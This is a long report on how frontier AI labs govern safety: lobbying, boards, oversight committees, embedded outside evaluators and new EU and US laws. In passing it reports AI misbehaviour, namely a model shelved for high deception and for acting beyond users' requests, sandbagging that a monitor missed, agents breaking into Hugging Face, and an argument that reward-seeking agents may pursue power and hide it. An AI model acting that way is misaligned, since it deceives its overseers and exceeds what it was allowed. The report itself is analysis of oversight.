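Suppose a lab's tests show that a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Its policy chief has to explain this to officials, who may need to prepare hospitals or change how laboratories sell DNA. In the same week, the legislature is debating a bill that would let the state delay such models, and the policy chief's job is to weaken that bill. A more alarming briefing would strengthen the case for it. The policy chief could make the briefing less alarming without lying, by spending ten minutes on the safeguards and two on the virus.

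SB 1047, a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, tested how labs handle this conflict. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm.

OpenAI opposed the bill. Kwon wrote to Wiener that it would slow innovation and could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that the federal government should regulate frontier AI because it affects national security. Wiener replied that the bill covered any company doing business in California, so companies couldn't avoid it by leaving the state, and that Kwon hadn't criticized any specific provision. Google and Meta also objected. Meta argued that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models by making developers liable for what other people did with the models.

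Musk, whose company xAI would also have had to comply, supported the bill. He said governments should regulate AI like any other technology that might endanger the public.

In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill if the legislature changed it. It wanted the state to punish companies after a catastrophe if their safety plans had been poor, rather than enforce particular precautions beforehand. It also asked legislators to drop a proposed state agency. They accepted many of its suggestions, and in August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", adding that he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

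Opponents of SB 1047 had a serious argument about testing. *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides*, a Bloomberg Government opinion article, objected that the bill would have based liability on "ambiguous and underdeveloped testing standards". In 2026, Anthropic made a similar complaint about its own tests when it dropped its commitment to pause. If a lab can't tell whether its model is dangerous, a court will struggle as well. But the same uncertainty makes it harder for the lab to promise that no catastrophe will happen, and somebody has to bear the losses if one does.

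Some of the labs' staff disagreed with their lobbyists. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter urging Newsom to lead on AI regulation, according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Asks Trump for Relief From State AI Regulations*. A company's official position may therefore reveal little about what the people who build its models believe.

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, a narrower bill that dealt mostly with disclosure. Anthropic endorsed it that September. The company preferred a federal law but argued that AI would keep advancing before Washington agreed on one. It also said the bill would legally require practices that leading labs already followed, so that competition couldn't push them to disclose less.

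OpenAI didn't endorse SB 53. In August 2025, Lehane urged Newsom to treat labs as complying with state rules if they had made certain federal or European safety commitments. His letter didn't mention the bill by name. Brundage, who could now speak freely, called the letter "misleading garbage". Newsom signed the bill in September, and OpenAI then welcomed it as a step toward a single national approach. By July 2026, Lehane was promoting California's law as a model for other states. Curi reported that OpenAI had influenced the law.

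The evidence suggests that OpenAI has accepted, usually late, rules that require disclosure and has resisted rules that would let a state punish it or stop a release. One critic, writing at jeanne-s, makes the broader claim that OpenAI has worked against regulation each time a binding rule was under consideration, starting with the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI's support for audits in Illinois is a counterexample.

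Anthropic partly followed the same pattern in 2024, since it too wanted the state to wait until harm had occurred. But it supported both bills earlier and accepted costs it wasn't sure about. Its 2026 proposal to let the government block releases is harder to explain as self-interest. Expensive tests might hurt small competitors most, but a company that mainly wanted an advantage could have asked for something that didn't threaten its own launches.

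### Who writes the system card

System cards are the fullest account most labs give of a new model's risks, and the people who write them are much less prominent than Lehane or Clark. At OpenAI, Brundage's policy research teams drove the first several cards, and the work later moved to the safety team. David Robinson, who led that team's transparency work, wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He left in the autumn of 2026, complaining that the rush between launches left too little time for care.

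The person who writes a card depends on others for nearly everything in it. Testers supply the scores, researchers describe the training, and security staff explain the safeguards. The writer can't report results for tests nobody ran. If researchers keep changing the model until the last few days, some scores may come from an earlier version, and the writer has to find out whether the difference matters.

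The launch date is also the author's deadline. Suppose the model does surprisingly well on a hacking test two days before release. A careful author would want to check whether the result was a fluke, which might take a week. Unless someone delays the launch, the author must either publish a number that nobody understands or describe it so vaguely that readers won't notice it.

Executives can also decide that a release doesn't need a model card, or that the card can be published later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card several weeks later, when many people were already using the model.

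Still, these authors do more than publicity. The Astra card disclosed how poorly a monitor detected the model's deliberate underperformance, which a publicist would probably have left out. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes Robinson saying that his former colleagues "try to make good choices". But readers can't tell which other results the company chose to omit.

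Labs could fix part of this without giving the author any power over the launch. They could let the author see every test result, including those from abandoned tests, and list in the card the tests whose results it doesn't report.

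## Who can check or overrule the executives

Boards, trustees and outside evaluators can all restrain a lab's executives. A board can usually dismiss the chief executive, while an evaluator can only examine evidence and report on it. The strength of each check depends partly on what they can see, what they can stop and who appoints them. OpenAI's directors had about as much formal power as a board can have when they dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned as chief executive within five days.

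### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company and had six members, including Altman and Greg Brockman. On November 17, the other four dismissed Altman as CEO and removed Brockman as chair. They were OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Quora's chief executive, Adam D'Angelo. In a public statement, they accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with them but gave almost no details.

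The four directors who removed Altman needed nobody's permission, since investors had no vote on the board. But they couldn't run an AI lab without its staff or computing power, and Microsoft supplied most of the computing power. Brockman resigned the day Altman was removed. Microsoft offered jobs to both men and to anyone who wanted to follow them, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Sutskever, one of the four directors, also signed it. Many employees also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, might have collapsed.

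Late on November 21, the directors agreed to bring Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him.

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's removal for OpenAI and concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their authority, but that his conduct did not require removing him. It also found that they had not expected to destabilize the company. The directors had prepared the legal step of removing Altman, but they had not secured a lasting successor or Microsoft's support, or prepared an explanation that employees could weigh against their loyalty to him.

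The board had also struggled to see what the company was doing. Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. WilmerHale found that concerns about product safety had not caused Altman's dismissal. Even so, if Toner is right, the directors relied on Altman for information they needed to supervise him.

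Formal power may still be useful. The same directors might have won if they had published their evidence or contested a less consequential decision. Dismissing a popular CEO threatens everyone's job and shares, whereas delaying one model by a month usually threatens neither. A board is more likely to use a power that doesn't put the whole company at risk.

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. Altman sat on it at first, alongside Taylor, D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon, joined that August. At that point the committee's job was to make recommendations, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon’s Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee*.

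The committee became more independent in September 2024, after it reviewed OpenAI's safety processes for 90 days. Kolter became chair and Altman left the committee. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command. The technology site The Decoder reported that senior managers would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases, and that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until its concerns were resolved.

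Accounts differ on how strong this power is. The Star's *Who is Zico Kolter?* (2025) describes a panel with the authority to halt releases. Kolter described a more limited power in an interview published by Fortune (2025), saying that members can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), a republished TechCrunch article, says the committee has the final say.

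The stronger reading is probably right, because of conditions that OpenAI accepted in October 2025. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, supervise charities in their states and could have challenged OpenAI's plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation. They let it go ahead on several conditions:

- Safety and security must take precedence over financial interests.
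- The committee stays under the nonprofit, which appoints the directors of the business and can remove them.
- The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the board of the business. He has "full observation rights" there, including access to its meetings and to safety information, according to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency.

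Kolter told the interviewer that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. Their main value is making those powers harder to remove. Before October 2025, the board could have weakened the committee with a vote, and now it would have to answer to two attorneys general for doing so.

"Final say" doesn't mean Kolter signs off on each model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no fixed step for the committee, so the committee has to notice a problem and intervene. That is hard for part-time directors, especially when events move as fast as they did with Astra.

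The way OpenAI chooses the committee's members is also a weakness. The nonprofit board selects its own directors, and Altman was one of them when the conditions took effect. Three of the committee's members also sat on the board of the business, so they were responsible for the success of a company whose products they might have to hold back. The rule that safety comes first gives them legal cover for doing so, but they would still see the lost revenue.

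### Has the committee ever delayed a release?

There is no public record of the committee delaying a model. Fortune reported that Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

The best candidate for a case in which the committee intervened is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September 2026, shortly before its planned October debut. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. But it was Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, who explained the decision, and NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns raised by the company's researchers. The committee may have pushed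 for the delay, approved it, or only heard about it afterwards.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since managers might tell the committee less if they expected their discussions to become public. However, outsiders can't tell whether the committee often forces changes or never does. OpenAI could publish a yearly count of the releases the committee delayed or restricted, which would reveal almost nothing about any particular model.

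Kolter has also said little in public about specific failures. By the time Astra was on sale in September 2026, he had not commented publicly on that summer's security incidents, according to Ammon News, and OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's request for his views.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

On September 9, 2026, Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit board and the committee. He previously worked at OpenAI, where he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. He also advises the US government on testing frontier models. He is keeping that role but will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from model evaluations.

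In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. Together, these figures imply that the annual risk rises to about 6% in the second and third years. Christiano cautioned that they express his subjective beliefs and don't come from a model that produces stable estimates.

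Christiano argues that AI may soon be able to do all the work of AI researchers, and that each improvement would then add more and better automated researchers. He thinks six months of this could bring more algorithmic progress than the field has made since 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He also argues that labs train AI agents to collect as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He believes recent incidents show that this danger is more than theoretical.

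OpenAI therefore gave a seat on its most powerful safety body to someone who had just written that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. That is a good sign, and so is his technical background, since Kolter had been the only AI researcher on the committee.

But the committee may be unable to act against the risk that Christiano, its newest member, considers most urgent. An AI system that speeds up its own development would be dangerous inside OpenAI, perhaps months before anyone decided to sell it. The committee oversees development as well as releases, but its strongest power under the attorneys general's conditions is to halt a release. It is less clear whether the committee could stop a training run or an internal project that uses an unreleased model.

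### The Mission Advisory Council

OpenAI also has a Mission Advisory Council, but very little about it is public. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 addressed their open letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and this council. Korbak and colleagues wrote that all three bodies "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI".

Their letter is good evidence that the council exists and that well-informed employees took it seriously. It doesn't show who sits on the council, who appoints them, or whether they can do more than advise. On its home page, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business, announces Christiano's appointment but doesn't mention the council. Judging by its name, the council probably advises on OpenAI's mission and has no power over releases. Until OpenAI describes it, outsiders shouldn't count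 it as a check on the executives.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Christiano had previously held an oversight role at Anthropic as one of the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). He left in 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. Other trustees have included Neil Buddy Shah, who ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank.

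Anthropic chose the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and under the design it published in 2023 the trustees choose their own successors. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The number it elects was to grow over time until it reached a majority of the board. The trust elected Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

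The trustees have a great deal of indirect power because they can choose directors who could dismiss Dario Amodei, though they can't dismiss him themselves. Directors don't take orders from the trustees once in office, so the trustees have to pick people whose judgment they trust and then wait. This is too slow to affect a release planned for next week.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trustees powers that work faster. They can request an outside review of a Risk Report and have the right to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and the company must brief them regularly. Without the right of approval, Anthropic could pick a lenient reviewer. The briefings should let the trustees hear about a problem before they receive a finished report.

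The trustees can directly block a decision only when it rests heavily on a comparison with competitors. Otherwise, they can object, ask for an outside review or change the board, but the model might already have been on sale for weeks by then.

The trust is better protected from commercial pressure than OpenAI's committee, because its members don't sit on the company's board and the CEO has no vote on who joins them. But OpenAI's committee can act directly on a release. The attorneys general also have a continuing interest in what happens to the committee, whereas Anthropic mostly wrote the trust's rules itself. Under the 2023 design, a large enough majority of shareholders can change those rules without the trustees' consent.

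Neither body has solved the problem that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, when employees threatened to follow the chief executive it had dismissed. Amodei's staff might well do the same if directors elected by the trust dismissed him, and the trust has no money or computing power to offer them. The trustees would need to persuade them to stay, which would be easier if the evidence against him were already public.

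### Alphabet's ordinary board

Google DeepMind has no equivalent of either body. It answers to the board of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation whose directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. The directors can dismiss Sundar Pichai, Koray Kavukcuoglu's boss, and could order Pichai to stop a release. They have no special duty to put safety first, and no outside trustee or public official has a say in choosing them.

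Shareholders elect the directors every year, but Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold special shares that carry slightly more than half of the votes. In practice, the two of them can decide who sits on the board. Brin returned to hands-on work on Google's Gemini models in 2023, so he helps build the technology that the board is supposed to oversee.

One advantage of such concentrated control is that if Page and Brin wanted to hold back a dangerous model, investors couldn't outvote them. A company as large as Google would also survive the delay. But safety then depends on what two people believe, much as DeepMind's independence once depended on Demis Hassabis.

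Directors of a company this size also deal with many other subjects, including advertising, antitrust cases and cloud computing. The AGI Futures Council lets some of them discuss AI's long-term risks, but it only advises. OpenAI's committee, by contrast, exists to ask about safety, and its chair will look bad if it fails to do so.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Boards and trustees generally learn about a model from the managers they are supposed to check. They could get a second source from embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators with nearly the same continuing access to a lab as an employee.

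Amodei committed Anthropic to this in a September 2026 essay that urged other labs to do the same. He compared the assessors to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. On September 12, Altman promised that OpenAI, too, would give independent evaluators "employee-like access."

Anthropic acted first, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. METR has six people in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions. It is also working, on more limited terms, with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

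OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16. The arrangements differ considerably, as the table shows.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Limits on publishing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Risk from Anthropic's models, including how much AI speeds up its research | Six staff on site, with internal tools | Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions, and has to confirm anything Apollo learns only from employees |
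| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, and records from training, tests and monitoring | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks with a handful of models, including their unedited reasoning | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
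| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | The model's internal workings | Mostly reports to OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

None of these assessors can stop a release or a training run. Their influence depends on what they can tell the public, the board or the executives.

### How much the assessors can see

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, states that Transluce's access is "not comparable to" an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant any further access they request. But Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which should discourage OpenAI from refusing reasonable requests.

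Critics mostly compare the program with Altman's promise. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

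This restriction matters because an employee who knows that a test was flawed may not want to say so with the company listening, and documents seldom record which results people privately distrust. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners and the investigations but concluded that the program did not meet Altman's commitment. He thought Goodfire's part looked like contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. That seems fair. Goodfire's research on the inner workings of models may well help OpenAI make them safer, but that is different from checking the company on the public's behalf.

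METR's first assignment at OpenAI is more promising. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. The run is OpenAI's largest of this kind so far, so a serious problem there would be hard to dismiss as having no practical importance.

### Redactions, delays and disputes

Three weeks after Anthropic announced the arrangement, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

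Anthropic had a good reason for the redactions, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could make every competitor faster and increase the overall danger. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR was quite uncertain about how to put it together. Outside experts can't check METR's interpretation without seeing that evidence, so they have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is still an improvement, because METR has less reason to want a reassuring answer. METR was also able to disclose that there were redactions and list which kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

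Apollo Research has similar protection at OpenAI, which may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish information from employees only if it establishes the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most worrying of the known terms. Transluce will examine at least one such model, and the kind of danger Christiano describes would appear first in these models. OpenAI could have protected its legitimate secrets about them with redactions, as it does elsewhere.

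OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which is one of seven principles it set out in September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers routinely give software companies this time because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. A delay is harder to defend if assessors find that a model deceives its users and the delay lasts until after the launch, because it then protects the company more than the public.

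Transluce's agreement contains the clearest procedure for disputes. Disagreements about access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to the executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that doesn't resolve the matter, Transluce can also take its concerns directly to the committee. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted findings, including those about internal-only models. This addresses the problem Toner described, because the committee will have evidence that didn't come from OpenAI's managers.

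At Anthropic, METR's known recourse is publicity. Anthropic's trustees could add a more formal one by using their right to request an outside review.

### Whether the assessors are independent

METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI except computing power, devices and temporary workspace. Anthropic requires that its evaluators hold no equity in the company. Goodfire's position is more awkward because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned the idea down.

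Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. He also argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

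The most serious objection is that an AI lab can decline to renew an assessor's access if it dislikes the assessor's report. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors for that reason. Social ties between assessors and lab staff are harder to avoid, because few people can judge these models and most of those people know each other. These ties don't seem to have made METR especially lenient, since it published its view that Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

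An assessor who can't stop anything can still make it risky for executives to mislead their board, so Gyges probably goes too far in dismissing the arrangement altogether. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is more useful. It warns that the assessments may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

OpenAI's pilots will soon provide some evidence on whether labs punish critical assessors. Transluce's six-week pilot begins in early December 2026, and Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027, on terms not yet final. If it publishes findings that embarrass OpenAI and still gets the deeper access it wants, there will be less reason to fear such punishment.

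## What laws and investors now require of named leaders

Labs created most of their safety posts and committees voluntarily and could abolish many of them just as easily. The European Union and California now require labs to explain how they manage severe risks internally, and New York will do so from January 1, 2027. None of these laws makes a specific officer personally liable for releasing a dangerous model. Securities law comes closer, because investors can sue individual directors over a misleading prospectus, but it doesn't protect other people whom a model might harm.

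### From promises to legal duties

At the White House in July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, promised to test their models before release, let outsiders look for flaws, and publish what the models could and couldn't do. xAI, which Elon Musk had only just launched, was not among them. The companies didn't promise to put a specific person in charge of this work. They intended the commitments to last until regulations on the same subjects took effect, and the document contained no penalties for breaking them.

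The sixteen companies that made commitments in Seoul in May 2024, this time including xAI, went further. They agreed to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" for carrying out their safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. These commitments were still voluntary, and no regulator could penalize Anthropic when it dropped its own commitment to pause in February 2026.

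The legal duties that followed differ considerably in how much they ask about senior roles.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What it requires of leaders | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Companies that sign the Code divide risk management among executives, auditors and the board | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
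| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Companies describe their internal governance and pass staff warnings to officers and directors | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | Companies publish and follow a safety framework | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| US securities law | Applies to Anthropic as a listed company | Directors answer for the prospectus, and the chief executive and finance chief certify later reports | Damages to investors, and penalties from regulators |

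### The EU's four responsibilities

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. Companies offering such models must test them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) turns these brief duties into detailed commitments. Signing is voluntary, but companies that follow the Code can use it to show they comply with the Act. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called the Code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

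The chapter divides responsibility for severe risks into four parts: ownership, support and monitoring, assurance, and oversight. In a lab that followed its model arrangement, the head of research would own the risk that a new model could help hackers, because research created that risk. A chief risk officer would assess the risk and monitor how research handled it. An internal auditor would check whether the system worked and report to the board. A board committee, or another independent body, would oversee everything.

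The most important condition is that the chief risk officer, who supports and monitors the work, must belong to the company's executive management and "must not also be responsible" for activities such as research or product development. This sensibly addresses the conflict of interest at Anthropic and OpenAI, because a lab can have both an expert who helps build the model and an independent executive who checks the work.

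However, the Code allows other arrangements that suit a company's structure. A company that uses this one is presumed to have allocated responsibility properly. A lab without a chief risk officer isn't necessarily breaking its commitment, but it may have to explain more about how it allocates responsibility.

The board and senior management must also see that the people responsible get enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Code suggests ways to tell whether staff can challenge a decision, such as anonymous surveys on whether they feel comfortable raising concerns.

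Labs that sign must also normally give the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time the model goes on the market, unredacted except where national security law requires otherwise. They can have up to 15 more business days if they send an interim report. If a model is involved in a serious incident, the first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death. These deadlines apply even if the company only reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm.

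A lab with a clear chain of responsibility can meet these deadlines more easily. Two days is little time to work out who may contact the AI Office, especially if security staff, researchers and lawyers disagree about what happened.

### Who signed, and what the EU can enforce

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, in August 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories of the full Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta isn't on the list, but it must still obey the AI Act and show its compliance another way.

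The Act's duties for these models began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission's powers include demanding information, getting access to models, recalling models and fining companies. Models that were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

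### How Anthropic's posts fit

Anthropic signed the whole Code, and it has published enough about its Responsible Scaling Policy for outsiders to compare its roles with the four responsibilities. That comparison could be wrong, because Anthropic may have assigned some of the work differently in documents that only regulators see.

| EU responsibility | Closest match at Anthropic | How well it fits |
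| --- | --- | --- |
| Ownership | Dario Amodei as CEO and Jared Kaplan as chief science officer | Well, since both help lead the work that creates the risk |
| Support and monitoring | Kaplan as Responsible Scaling Officer | Poorly, since Kaplan also helps lead research |
| Assurance | A yearly outside review of procedures, and METR's team in the company's offices | Partly, since the review ignores outcomes and METR can't examine everything |
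| Oversight | The board, with some rights for the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Fairly well, though the policy gives the work to the full board and not to a safety committee |

The main problem is that Kaplan both owns the risk and monitors it, two jobs that the Code's model arrangement separates. Anthropic could fix this without losing his expertise by having him continue to approve Risk Reports as a risk owner, while an executive outside research takes over the monitoring with a few testers of their own.

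OpenAI has a similar gap. Mark Chen and Mia Glaese are natural owners of the risks from its research, but Saachi Jain, the obvious person to monitor them, reports to Glaese. OpenAI's chief compliance officer might formally take on the monitoring, but would need technical staff to do it well.

A lab that wanted to publish its own version of this table could model it on METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a draft written for an imaginary lab. The framework draws on both the EU Code and California's law and has a section on defining responsibilities.

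### What California makes labs disclose

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50.

California's *SB 53* requires these developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure staff carry it out, and explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The company doesn't have to name anyone or specify who can veto these decisions, so Google's three sentences on governance might well be enough to comply.

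The law makes it harder to weaken a framework quietly. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can also fine a company that breaks its own published rules.

This gives labs a reason to promise less in the document the law covers. In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework for the California law, separate from its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary. OpenAI also has a governance framework for its legal duties alongside its Preparedness Framework. A promise about who approves a release means more in a document the state can enforce, though labs may have good reasons for keeping two documents, since regulators in different places ask for different things.

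Large developers must also assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and send summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. This is one of the few duties that apply before a release. A California Legislature analysis shows that amendments exempted the assessments from public disclosure and made the summaries confidential. The state may therefore learn about a dangerous internal project months before the public does, but the state relies on the company's own account.

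Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The legislature defined these incidents narrowly, limiting several categories to those that cause harm. The theft of model weights, for example, counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without causing harm, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

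The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face shows how much the definition of a reportable incident matters. It looks like the kind of serious cybersecurity breach that a signatory of the EU Code must report within five days, but it might not have qualified in California, because nobody is known to have died or been injured.

### Warnings that reach the directors

SB 53 may affect senior leaders most through its rules for whistleblowers. Large developers must give employees who work on the risk of critical incidents an anonymous way to report a serious danger or a violation of the law. PRIA, another legislative tracker, notes that the company must give employees who file a report monthly updates and brief its officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person.

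This part of the law may change little at Anthropic, which already gives its board quarterly updates on reports of possible policy violations. It matters more at a lab whose managers would prefer to settle complaints themselves. A director who has received a written warning will find it hard to claim later that they didn't know.

However, legislators removed contractors from the protections, which probably also excludes the embedded assessors from METR and Apollo Research. Those assessors can publish some of what they find, but ordinary contractors who test models often have no right to publish.

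California's attorney general enforces the penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The legislature cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or $1 million about every eight minutes. If revenue stayed at that level for a year, the largest EU fine would be roughly $2 billion. A lab's lawyers will take both laws seriously, but only the EU fine is large enough to change the business case for a launch.

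### New York's final text

The RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on March 27, 2026.

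The amendments brought the law much closer to California's. Large developers must publish and follow a framework, file disclosures with the state, and report safety incidents. They will have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it occurred, compared with 15 days in California.

The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. The final text seems to have replaced this duty with California's approach, under which companies describe their governance practices. If so, New York dropped the most direct requirement for a responsible leader in any of these laws.

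New York could still bring the requirement back through regulation. The Act gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls some of the Act's provisions "a marked departure" from California's law. The department already requires the banks and insurers it supervises to appoint a chief information security officer who reports to the board. That officer and the chief executive also sign a yearly statement about the firm's compliance with the cybersecurity rules. Adapting these requirements to AI labs would take only modest changes, though the department may lack the authority or the wish to do so.

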